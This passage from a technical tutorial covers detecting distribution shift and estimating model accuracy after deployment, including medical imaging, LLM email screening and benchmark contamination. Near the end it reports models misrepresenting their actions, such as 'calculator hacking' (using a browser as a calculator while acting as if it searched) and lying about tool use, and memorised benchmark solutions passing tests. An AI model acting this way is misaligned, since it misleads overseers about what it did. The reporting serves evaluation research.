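Like a basic control chart, Burger's chart does not accumulate evidence from one day to the next. If the daily p-values stayed between 0.06 and 0.30 for a month, no point would cross a line at 0.05, although such a run would be very unlikely in an unchanged stream. A second panel could show the martingale's capital on a logarithmic scale, with an alarm line at 100. Staff could use the first panel to find unusual days and the second to judge whether the stream had changed.

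## Finding out whether a shift harms accuracy, and responding

An alarm is evidence that the incoming images have changed, but the classifier may still be as accurate as before, which was the case with the new views of objects in COIL-100. Before acting, a hospital has to measure the classifier's error on the new images or estimate it under defensible assumptions.

### Two labelling rules that fit the same data

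Suppose a simplified classifier in the invented X-ray example diagnoses pneumonia whenever the lung contains a shadow. Two rules for the correct diagnosis fit all the held-out images:

- **Rule A:** a shadow always means pneumonia.
- **Rule B:** a shadow means pneumonia on images from the original scanners, but on images from the third hospital's scanner it is a harmless artefact.

The rules agree on every held-out image because none came from the new scanner. If 30% of the new images contain a shadow, the classifier's accuracy across all the new images is 100% under rule A and 70% under rule B. The held-out data and the unlabelled new images are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to calculate which figure is right.

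Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this. For an arbitrary classifier, labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine the new accuracy only if some assumption about the shift leaves exactly one possible $P(y\mid x)$ for the new inputs. Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions. Each allows the developer to estimate accuracy by reweighting the $n$ held-out examples:

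$$\widehat{\text{acc}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

The weight is $p_{\text{new}}(x_i)/p_{\text{old}}(x_i)$ under covariate shift and $p_{\text{new}}(y_i)/p_{\text{old}}(y_i)$ under label shift. Under label shift, the developer can estimate the new class frequencies from the classifier's predictions, using the matrix $C$ from black-box shift detection.

The two assumptions can give different answers from the same data. Suppose 10% of patients at the original hospitals have pneumonia, and a shadow appears in 90% of pneumonia cases and 10% of other patients. The classifier is 90% accurate there, and 18% of its images contain a shadow. At a new hospital, 26% of images contain one.

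| Assumption | What stays the same | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Half of the images with a shadow show pneumonia, and about 1% of the others | 86% |
| Label shift | A shadow appears in 90% of pneumonia cases and 10% of other patients | 90% |

The unlabelled images can't show which row applies, so choosing one requires knowledge of the hospital. Neither the covariate-shift estimate nor weighted calibration can correct for kinds of input that the old data lack. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most research on estimating performance makes strong assumptions about where the change originates, but a change of patients and a fault in the data can occur together.

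### Testing for a rise in error

A hospital that can obtain correct diagnoses, even with a delay, doesn't need these assumptions. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test directly for harm:

1. Calculate an upper confidence bound $U$ on the model's original error from labelled held-out data.
2. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest acceptable rise in error.
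3. After each new label, calculate a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the average error since deployment. This bound has to hold at all times at once, which requires the same kind of argument as Ville's inequality.
4. Raise an alarm if $L_t>U+\varepsilon$.

If both bounds hold, the average deployed error is at least $L_t$ and the original error is at most $U$. If the true rise in error is also within the tolerance $\varepsilon$, then $L_t$ is at most $U+\varepsilon$. A false alarm can therefore happen only if at least one bound is wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever the type of shift.

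Suppose the X-ray classifier gets 100 of the 1,001 ID test images wrong. The upper bound on its original error is then about 12%, and a tolerance of 5 percentage points puts the alarm line at 17%. If the error rises to 22% as soon as the classifier is deployed, an ordinary confidence interval would need about 260 labels for its lower end to rise above 17%, and a bound that holds at all times would need more.

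In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on ordinary handwritten digits, then fed it altered ones in batches of 50. They counted a change as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them was not consistently harmful, but moving them within the image was, although people would probably find that change the easiest to handle. In another experiment, a model gave a set of possible labels for each CIFAR-10 photograph, and harm meant that the set missed the correct label more often, by over 5 percentage points. Only the densest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. Fog did less harm to a version of the model that gave larger sets, so the same shift can harm one model but not another.

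A long period of good performance can delay the alarm, because the test tracks the average error since deployment. If the error is 10% for 200 days and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 108 days to pass 17%. As with martingales, the remedy is to restart, here by starting a new test at every time point. If each test has a false-alarm limit of $\delta$, the average wait for a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ time points. With 20 labels a day and a new test at each label, $\delta$ must be about 1/7,300 for false alarms to be at least a year apart on average.

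### Auditing a random sample

Many hospitals can't label images every day. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews methods for detecting and correcting degraded models. It describes checks on labelled data as the most direct evidence of degradation, but better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring.

Suppose radiologists label 100 randomly chosen images from the third hospital and the classifier got 78 right. The Wilson interval for the true accuracy is

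$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $\hat p=0.78$, $n=100$ and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. This gives about 69% to 85%. If held-out accuracy was 90%, the audit is good evidence of a drop, but it barely settles whether the drop exceeds a tolerance of 5 percentage points. With 400 labels and the same share correct, the interval would be 74% to 82%, which would settle it.

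An audit of this size gives only a rough estimate of accuracy for small groups. If 10 of the 100 images show children and the classifier gets 8 of them right, the interval for accuracy on children runs from 49% to 94%. A hospital concerned about accuracy on children should label more images of them.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence* for estimating accuracy when new inputs have no labels. The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on those inputs. The share of new inputs above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy on the new inputs.

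Suppose the X-ray classifier is 90% accurate on held-out images, and its highest class probability exceeds 0.62 on 90% of them. If that probability exceeds 0.62 on 78% of the new images, the estimated accuracy on them is 78%.

The estimate can be accurate even if the classifier gets some images above the threshold wrong, as long as it gets the same number below the threshold right. Among 1,000 held-out images, 900 are above the threshold, but the classifier might get 40 of these wrong and 40 of the other 100 right. New confident errors can make the estimate too high. Suppose 390 of 500 new images exceed the threshold, but 50 of them show an unlisted disease that the classifier confidently labels as pneumonia. The method counts all 50 as correct and estimates an accuracy of 390/500 = 78%. If the other errors are still offset, the true accuracy is 340/500 = 68%.

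Garg and colleagues compared the method with two simpler estimates, the model's average confidence and the rate at which two separately trained networks agree. The table gives each estimate's average error in percentage points, after the researchers calibrated the networks' confidence on held-out data. In the last three rows, the networks learned broad classes, such as kinds of animal, from some of each class's subtypes.

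| Data | Average confidence | Agreement of two networks | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| 17 classes of living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| 17 classes of living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| 26 classes of objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

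Thresholded confidence was the best of the three methods in every row, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large to tell whether accuracy has fallen by 5 points. A hospital might encounter new subtypes, for example when a known disease takes an unfamiliar form.

Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which a classifier relies partly on a misleading clue, such as a hospital's mark on the image. They prove that the estimate converges to the true accuracy if only the strength of the clue changes, but it can be too high if the genuinely informative feature changes too.

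More recent work tries to rely less on the model's own confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based only on the deployed model become less reliable as a shift biases its predictions, and adds evidence from a large general-purpose model. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares many performance estimators on medical images, including versions that treat each predicted class separately. Some of its tests contain only the two rarest classes, for which a single threshold set mostly by common diagnoses could give misleading estimates.

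### Predicting which inputs the model gets wrong

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues adapt the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas by training a second model to predict the first model's error. The predictions don't have to be accurate, because the test uses only whether each one exceeds a threshold. The developer uses labelled held-out data to choose the threshold that catches the most large errors while at most 20% of the inputs above it have small errors. The test then tracks the share of new inputs whose predicted error exceeds the threshold.

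Suppose 10% of held-out X-rays exceed the threshold, with the classifier wrong on 8% of the held-out set and right on the other 2%. If 25% of new X-rays exceed the threshold, the classifier is wrong on at least $25\%-2\%=23\%$ of all new X-rays, apart from sampling error. This assumes that the share of X-rays that exceed the threshold but are classified correctly does not grow after deployment. A scanner that made easy images look difficult would violate the assumption and could cause a false alarm. Like any test on inputs alone, this method would also miss errors caused by a new definition of an enlarged heart.

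Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of shifts in four tabular datasets by removing some kinds of example from the training data and gradually bringing them back. The second model's predictions explained less than 30% of the variation in error, but the test still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of those alarms were false. This comparison slightly overstates the first test's advantage, because the researchers judged each test against a version of itself that used the true errors, and those two versions did not always classify the same shifts as harmful.

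Their experiment on US census data counted any rise in the model's error as harmful. They trained a model to predict income in each state in 2014 and applied it to other states and years. The test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, with about 2% false alarms, while averaging the predicted errors detected only 1%. An alarm from this test is therefore worth taking seriously, but the absence of one doesn't rule out a harmful shift.

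### Adding a few labels

A small number of labels can remove the need to trust the second model. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, another model supplies a synthetic label $\tilde y$ for every input, and true labels $y$ for a few inputs correct the bias. With $N$ unlabelled and $n$ labelled inputs, a basic version of the estimated error is

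$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\ell(f(x),\tilde y)+\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)-\ell(f(x),\tilde y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Suppose radiologists label 20 of a day's 500 X-rays. The classifier disagrees with the synthetic labels on 14% of the other 480. Among the 20, it is wrong on five according to the radiologists but on three according to the synthetic labels. The correction is $(5-3)/20=0.10$, or 10 percentage points, which raises the estimated error from 14% to 24%.

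The estimate is right on average, even with bad synthetic labels, as long as the labelled inputs are a random sample of the same stream. If radiologists labelled only difficult images, the correction would be wrong. Good synthetic labels make the correction vary less from day to day, which allows an earlier alarm. The full method also multiplies the synthetic terms by a weight learned from earlier data, so that it relies less on the synthetic labels when they are poor.

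The researchers compared it with the labels-only test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. Each time step had one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones.

| Task | Step at which the error passes the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with synthetic labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy photographs | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| A language model answering harder questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

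Adding synthetic labels shortened the delay by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. A monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm on the photographs. The experiments allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 25%, so a hospital with a stricter limit should expect longer delays. On the question-answering task, the average alarm came at about step 509 with a small language model as the labeller and step 450 with GPT-4.1.

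### Training models to disagree

Another test, suggested by the two labelling rules at the start of this section, is to look for other models that fit the training data equally well but give different answers on the new inputs. If these models exist, the training data do not determine the right answers for those inputs. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) search for such models with a method called Detectron, described in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*.

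They train new classifiers to match the deployed one on its training data and to contradict it on a small set of $m$ new inputs. For a new input that the deployed model $f$ assigns to class $f(x)$, a classifier with probabilities $\hat y_c$ for $N$ classes has the loss

$$\tilde\ell=-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\ne f(x)}\log\hat y_c,$$

which is lowest when it divides the probability equally among the other classes. This loss has a weight of $1/(m+1)$. By a rough counting argument, contradicting the model on all $m$ inputs then earns less than one unit, so it isn't worth giving up agreement on even one training example.

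A flexible network can learn to disagree with the deployed one even on ordinary inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure on 100 held-out sets, each the same size as the set of new inputs, and raise an alarm only if the new inputs produce more disagreement than 95 of the held-out sets. A variant compares how uncertain the group of classifiers becomes. The table compares how often this variant and the KS tests on softmax outputs, described in the section on batches, detected a shift.

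| New data | Test | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes | Softmax | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| | Detectron | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | Softmax | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Heart patients in other health systems | Softmax | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| | Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% |

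Detectron detected a new hospital from 10 images, but accuracy fell significantly in all three cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether it ignores harmless shifts. The deployed model may also be right when the new classifiers disagree with it. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the test can miss harmful shifts if the type of model is too simple for the task, and that its alarms could prevent useful models from being used for patients who differ from those in the training data.

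Detectron needs the training data every time it runs, which a hospital using a vendor's model may not have. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* describes a later method that also measures disagreement but needs no training data after deployment. The method's guarantees depend on assumptions, and its detection rates varied more between runs.

### Evidence from hospitals and the demands of regulators

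In medical studies, drift has sometimes matched changes in performance and sometimes not. Of the studies described earlier, *Rethinking external validation for the target population* found that larger differences went with larger errors, while Guan and Zhou found a counterexample.

Kore and colleagues also examined real chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged and found that monitoring performance alone was a poor way to detect drift in the images. Badea and colleagues, discussing the same study, say that signals based on images and outputs could change differently from the model's overall performance. For example, average accuracy could stay steady while a new group of patients arrived, so a hospital has reason to monitor both these signals and performance.

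*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a system called CheXstray, which combines scanner metadata, predicted probabilities and image features into a single drift measure. A single measure is easy to track, but staff still have to look at its parts to find out what changed. FAMOS also notes that only a few reports describe monitoring systems in operation.

Regulators ask about performance as well as inputs. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medical software emphasises prospective, statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. The paper also cites a study in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a post-deployment surveillance plan. Once the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act apply, Article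 72 will require providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, though it doesn't prescribe a particular statistical test. A drift detector could help a provider decide when to investigate, but a label audit gives much more direct evidence of performance.

### Responding to an alarm

Badea and colleagues note that current guidance on healthcare monitoring asks hospitals to decide in advance how they will respond to an alarm. For the invented X-ray classifier, staff could take these steps in order:

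1. **Rule out a fault in the data pipeline.** A software update might invert the images or change their resolution. Staff can send archived images through the live system and check that the outputs match the old ones. After fixing a fault, they should repeat the shift test, because the patients or the scanner may have changed as well.
2. **Inspect the flagged images.** Staff can sort them by scanner, ward and time of day and compare them with unflagged images. If nearly all come from one scanner, the cause may be obvious.
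3. **Label a random sample as well as the flagged images.** The flagged images help to explain the problem, but their error rate does not apply to the whole stream.
4. **Restrict use or abstain.** The hospital can stop using the classifier on the affected scanner, or send flagged images to a radiologist without showing the classifier's answer.
5. **Retrain if necessary, then recalibrate on fresh held-out data.**

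The third step requires some care with the arithmetic. Suppose the detector flags 37 of a day's 500 images. Radiologists label all 37 and a random 63 of the other 463. The classifier got 20 of the flagged images right (54%) and 57 of the others (90%). Pooling the labels gives an accuracy of 77%, but this gives the flagged images far too much weight. The correct estimate weights each group by its size:

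$$\frac{37}{500}\times\frac{20}{37}+\frac{463}{500}\times\frac{57}{63}\approx88\%.$$

These figures also help with the fourth step. If radiologists handle the flagged images, the classifier's accuracy on the rest is about 90%, the same as on the held-out data. Abstaining on flagged images would help much less if the classifier also made many errors on unflagged ones.

Some shifts don't require retraining. For example, a new scanner might raise every predicted probability of pneumonia but leave the patients ranked in the same order, in which case a new decision threshold could be enough. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* explains that hospitals sometimes adjust such thresholds using their own past images, which works only while those images remain representative of new patients.

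If the developer retrains the model, images from the third hospital should go into all four sets from the section on dividing the data. The new test set should also include images from the original hospitals, because accuracy there may have fallen.

### Keeping OOD inputs out of the new calibration set

The developer has to decide what counts as normal before recalibrating. They can add images from the new scanner to the calibration set once the retrained classifier passes an audit on them. They should leave out images of the unlisted disease, because the classifier still has no correct label for them.

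If such images do get in, they limit how many similar ones the detector can find. Suppose 100 of 999 calibration images show the unlisted disease. At a level of 5%, the detector flags a new image only if at most 49 calibration images score at least as high. A new image of the disease is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 images of that disease, and it must be in the top 50 to raise an alarm. Its detection rate therefore can't exceed $50/101\approx50\%$, however good the score is. With $m$ such images among $n$, the limit is

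$$\frac{\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor}{m+1}$$

whenever this is below 1. With 200 images of the disease, it drops to 25%. Even a few such images raise the threshold for everything else, as in the earlier example with 13 of them.

Using only images that the old detector accepted would cause the opposite problem. It would exclude the highest-scoring 5% of normal images, so a new threshold set to flag 5% of the remaining normal images would flag 9.75% of all normal images. Repeating this would raise the rate to 14.3%. The developer should instead draw a random sample of recent images and have a radiologist remove those with confirmed unlisted conditions.

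Data from another hospital need a similar check. In *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025) test a small sample before accepting the rest. They treat the other hospital's data as a mixture in which a share $\pi$ are outliers, and reject the hospital if there is enough evidence that $\pi$ exceeds a chosen limit.

Suppose the X-ray developer tolerates 10% outliers and examines 100 images from a hospital. Even if all 10 outliers had conformal p-values of at most 0.05, only about 5% of the other 90 images should, for a total of about 14.5. If 30 images have such p-values, the share of outliers almost certainly exceeds 10%. The actual tests also allow for sampling error in the calibration set, and they limit the share of rejected hospitals that were acceptable. They don't limit how often a hospital with too many outliers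 passes, so the developer should still review a sample of images from the hospitals that pass.

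## Language models and their evaluation sets

The developer of the invented X-ray classifier has a list of its training images, so "in-distribution" has a definite meaning. A hospital that uses a general language model, for example to summarise radiology reports, usually has no such list, because the training text is vast and the company behind the model often keeps it secret. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly OOD data is hard to define for these models. To get a clear case of OOD data, the researchers train a small model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then add typos.

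*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, measures how much its OOD images overlap in meaning with the training data of open models, and finds little overlap for most of them. It uses this as evidence that the images are also OOD for closed models. That inference holds only if closed models were trained on similar data to the open ones, which outsiders can't check.

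Almost any prompt is partly familiar to a language model. A request to summarise a Portuguese report on a rare disease may combine a known language, format and task in a new way. Familiar parts don't guarantee a good answer, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that performance can drop abruptly when the language changes or the text uses very specialised jargon. The outputs are also open-ended, so they can't be marked right or wrong against a fixed list of diagnoses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore counts people's goals, the way they interact with the model and even the scoring rule as part of the distribution that can shift.

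### Tested prompts as the reference

The hospital does know which prompts it has tested. If radiologists have checked the model's summaries of 999 reports, the hospital can use those reports as the reference sample and test whether a new report resembles any for which it has measured the model's errors. The area of applicability is based on the same reasoning, applied to maps.

This reference can omit kinds of input that the training distribution covers, and include kinds that it lacks. The model's training text may contain millions of legal documents, but the hospital hasn't measured how well the model summarises them. The hospital's private abbreviations may be absent from the training text, but if they appear throughout the 999 reports, the measured error rate already includes their effect. The coverage measures from earlier apply here too, with language, report type and length as the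 recorded factors.

### Scores for prompts and answers

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. The *perplexity* of a prompt with $L$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is a density score, so it shares the weakness of density models for images, which can assign high likelihood to unusual inputs. A prompt that repeats one word a thousand times is very odd, but it has a low perplexity because the repetition soon becomes predictable.

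In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) showed that the perplexity of a model's *output* is also unreliable. They trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and gave it texts from other sources. For some CNN articles, it produced the summary "All images are copyrighted".

They then tried distances between *embeddings*. A language model represents each token by an internal vector, its *hidden state*, and averaging these vectors gives one embedding $z$ for the whole text. Ren and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 embeddings from the BBC data and another to 10,000 from general web text. Their relative score is the difference between two Mahalanobis distances:

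$$s_{\text{rel}}(x)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)-(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0),$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ describe the web text. This works like the density ratios with a background model. The table gives AUROCs for separating BBC articles from two other sources.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.909 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the article | 0.651 | 0.974 |
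| Relative distance of the article | 0.828 | 0.998 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.958 | 0.998 |
| Classifier trained to tell BBC articles from web text | 0.997 | 1.000 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing at detecting articles from other news publishers. The embedding scores did much better there, but for a translation model, no score separated legal texts from the training domain with an AUROC above 0.51. Ren and colleagues found that the legal texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did, which may be the reason.

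Averaging can also hide what is unusual about a text. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, give an example with two tokens per text. In normal texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In OOD texts, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so no score based on the average can tell them apart. AP-OOD instead learns a vector $w$ and takes a weighted average:

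$$\bar z=\sum_s a_s z_s,\qquad a_s=\frac{e^{\beta w^\top z_s}}{\sum_r e^{\beta w^\top z_r}}.$$

With $w=(1,1)$ and $\beta=1$, the normal texts move to about (0.96, 0.96), while the OOD texts stay at (0, 0).

On the same BBC summarisation task, AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 4.7% over four OOD datasets, compared with 27.8% for the best competing method and 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance. On English-to-French translation, the improvement was only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so the detector still missed most OOD sentences. The summarisation result is less of an advance than it seems, because the simple classifier of Ren and colleagues had already reached an AUROC of 0.997 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where AP-OOD reached 0.975. That classifier used general web text, which AP-OOD did not use here.

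Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, apply embedding distances to safety. They collect about 40,000 harmless prompts, turn each into an embedding with three separate models, and treat prompts with unusual neighbours as potentially harmful. When the threshold catches 95% of harmful texts, their method flags 2.0% of safe prompts on one benchmark of offensive language, compared with 75.2% for the best baseline. (They call this figure FPR@95, but it is a false-alarm rate and not the FPR95 of earlier sections.)

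The safe prompts in this comparison come from collections of instructions and the harmful texts from other datasets, so the detector may be responding partly to the source of a text. A harmless question on a new topic can look unusual, and someone can ask for something harmful in ordinary words, contrary to Ganguly and colleagues' argument that attacks must deviate from natural language. Two of their four neighbour measures also depend on the other prompts in the batch, which makes it hard to set a fixed threshold with conformal p-values.

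Other scores try to predict wrong answers directly. One samples several answers to the same prompt, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers agree, two give a second answer and one gives a third, the entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln0.7+0.2\ln0.2+0.1\ln0.1)\approx0.80.$$

If all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero, even if they are all wrong. The score also requires ten answers instead of one. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of each next token as a classification, which allows OOD scores to be applied to a single answer. The paper reports strong accuracy on reasoning tasks.

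A developer with access to hidden states can train a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict errors from them. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, improved such probes on questions about trivia, mathematics and medicine, but found them difficult to transfer between very different datasets. Hidden states may also add little to the information in the outputs. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the available output signals into one strong predictor. Adding hidden states to this predictor raised its AUROC by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions. A hospital that can use a model only through a vendor's interface may therefore lose little without access to hidden states.

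### Calibrating a language model that screens emails

A language model can also supply the score itself. *ConformalGuard* tests this on 39,935 emails from public collections. Three models rate how suspicious each email looks, from 0 to 1. BERT, a small language model, was fine-tuned on 26,202 of the emails, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o received only instructions.

The calibration set contains 2,000 emails, all confirmed as legitimate. The legitimate test emails come from only two archives, with 3,110 from Enron and 801 from the SpamAssassin project. The researchers removed duplicates and very short messages. A real company's confirmed legitimate emails would be a biased sample, probably with too few harmless emails that look suspicious. The researchers recommend matching the calibration emails to incoming ones on features such as whether they have full technical headers.

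They compared conformal calibration with a threshold chosen on ordinary validation data. The target false-alarm rate was 1%.

| Model | Distinct scores | False alarms, validation threshold | False alarms, conformal | Detection rate, validation threshold | Detection rate, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
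| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The two prompted models gave round numbers such as 0.9 and 0.95, so many emails had the same score. Suppose 5 of the 2,000 calibration emails score above 0.95 and 30 score exactly 0.95. A new email with a score of 0.95 has a p-value of 36/2,001, or about 1.8%, so the detector can't flag it at 1%. It can flag only emails with higher scores, which make up 0.25% of the legitimate ones. The false-alarm rate stays within the 1% limit, but the detector uses only a quarter of the false alarms it is allowed and misses many unwanted emails.

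Averaging three separate GPT-4o ratings gave 105 distinct scores. This raised the detection rate to 73.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

The comparison probably makes conformal calibration look better than it is. If Claude's validation threshold had a true false-alarm rate of 4%, it should have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, while a 1% target allows only 17. That gap is too large to be due to chance and more likely comes from how the validation method handled tied scores. A developer who counted how many validation emails each possible threshold flagged might have chosen the same threshold as the conformal method.

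Calibrating on one archive and testing on the other gives a rough idea of how much a biased calibration set matters. With BERT calibrated on Enron emails, the false-alarm rate on SpamAssassin emails was 2.1%, compared with 1.1% when both sets came from SpamAssassin. GPT-4o's rate on Enron emails rose from 0.1% to 1.7% when the calibration emails came from SpamAssassin. Claude's rate stayed below 1% in both cross-archive tests. At 50,000 legitimate emails a day, a rate of 2.1% produces 550 more false alarms than a rate of 1%.

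The detection rates may not carry over to real inboxes either. A simple text classifier could identify an email's source with 97.7% accuracy, so the models may have used the style of the archives as a clue. About 71% of the unwanted emails were spam rather than phishing, so the study is a weak test of phishing detection.

### Test items in the training data

A test item is held out only if the model never trained on it. Researchers can't assume that a published test is held out for a language model trained on much of the public internet. They call it *contamination* when test items or their answers appear in the training data.

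OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three models could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects, each with tests that a correct solution should pass. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details. Each model gave the original solution or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, and in one case Gemini needed only the problem's identification number.

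The tests also had faults. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a function name missing from the problem statement. A model that has memorized the original solution can pass such a test, so contamination can help most on the unfair problems. OpenAI selected these 138 problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500.

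OpenAI did not estimate in its audit how much contamination raised any model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, also rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

Contamination biases a reference sample, in part by raising measured accuracy. If a model solves 70% of new problems and 95% of those it has already seen, and 30% of the test items are contaminated, the measured accuracy is $0.7\times70\%+0.3\times95\%=77.5\%$.

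Second, calibration prompts that appeared in the training data can make the alarm threshold too low, because memorised text has unusually low perplexity. Suppose 400 of 999 calibration prompts appeared in the training data and all score lower than the other 599. If the threshold is the 50th highest score, it is set by the 599 new prompts alone. A detector meant to flag 5% of ordinary new prompts would then flag $50/600\approx8.3\%$.

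OpenAI suggests writing test items privately and filtering marked test material out of training data. For the hospital, recent reports that never left its own systems are a better reference than a public medical benchmark. Asking the model about test items can reveal contamination, but a model that fails to recite an item may still have trained on it.

### Evaluation prompts and production traffic

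Even an uncontaminated test can differ from real use. METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete, but only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. A system that completed all five could still have a true success rate as low as 55% on tasks like these, at 95% confidence. The result would be even weaker evidence about work that takes weeks. In an account of safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI writes that an evaluation should match real use in both the kinds of task and their length.

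Developers choose many test prompts because the prompts are difficult or likely to cause harm. This helps them find failures but not estimate how often those failures occur. The mistakes listed in OpenAI's developer guide, *Evaluation best practices*, include using test sets that don't reproduce the patterns of real users' requests.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI builds an evaluation from this traffic:

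1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after a user's message and let the new model write the next answer.
3. Have another model label the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools.
4. After release, apply the same labels to real conversations and compare the rates.

The simulation was tested on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. It correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Predictions based on a set of difficult prompts were correct in seven of those cases. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was not significantly better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

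The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation software and the live system, while changes in users' prompts mattered less. If the simulation software had matched the live system perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

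The sample also excludes conversations with attached files, business accounts and API requests. A hospital that sends its radiology reports through the API would find nothing like them in the simulation. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

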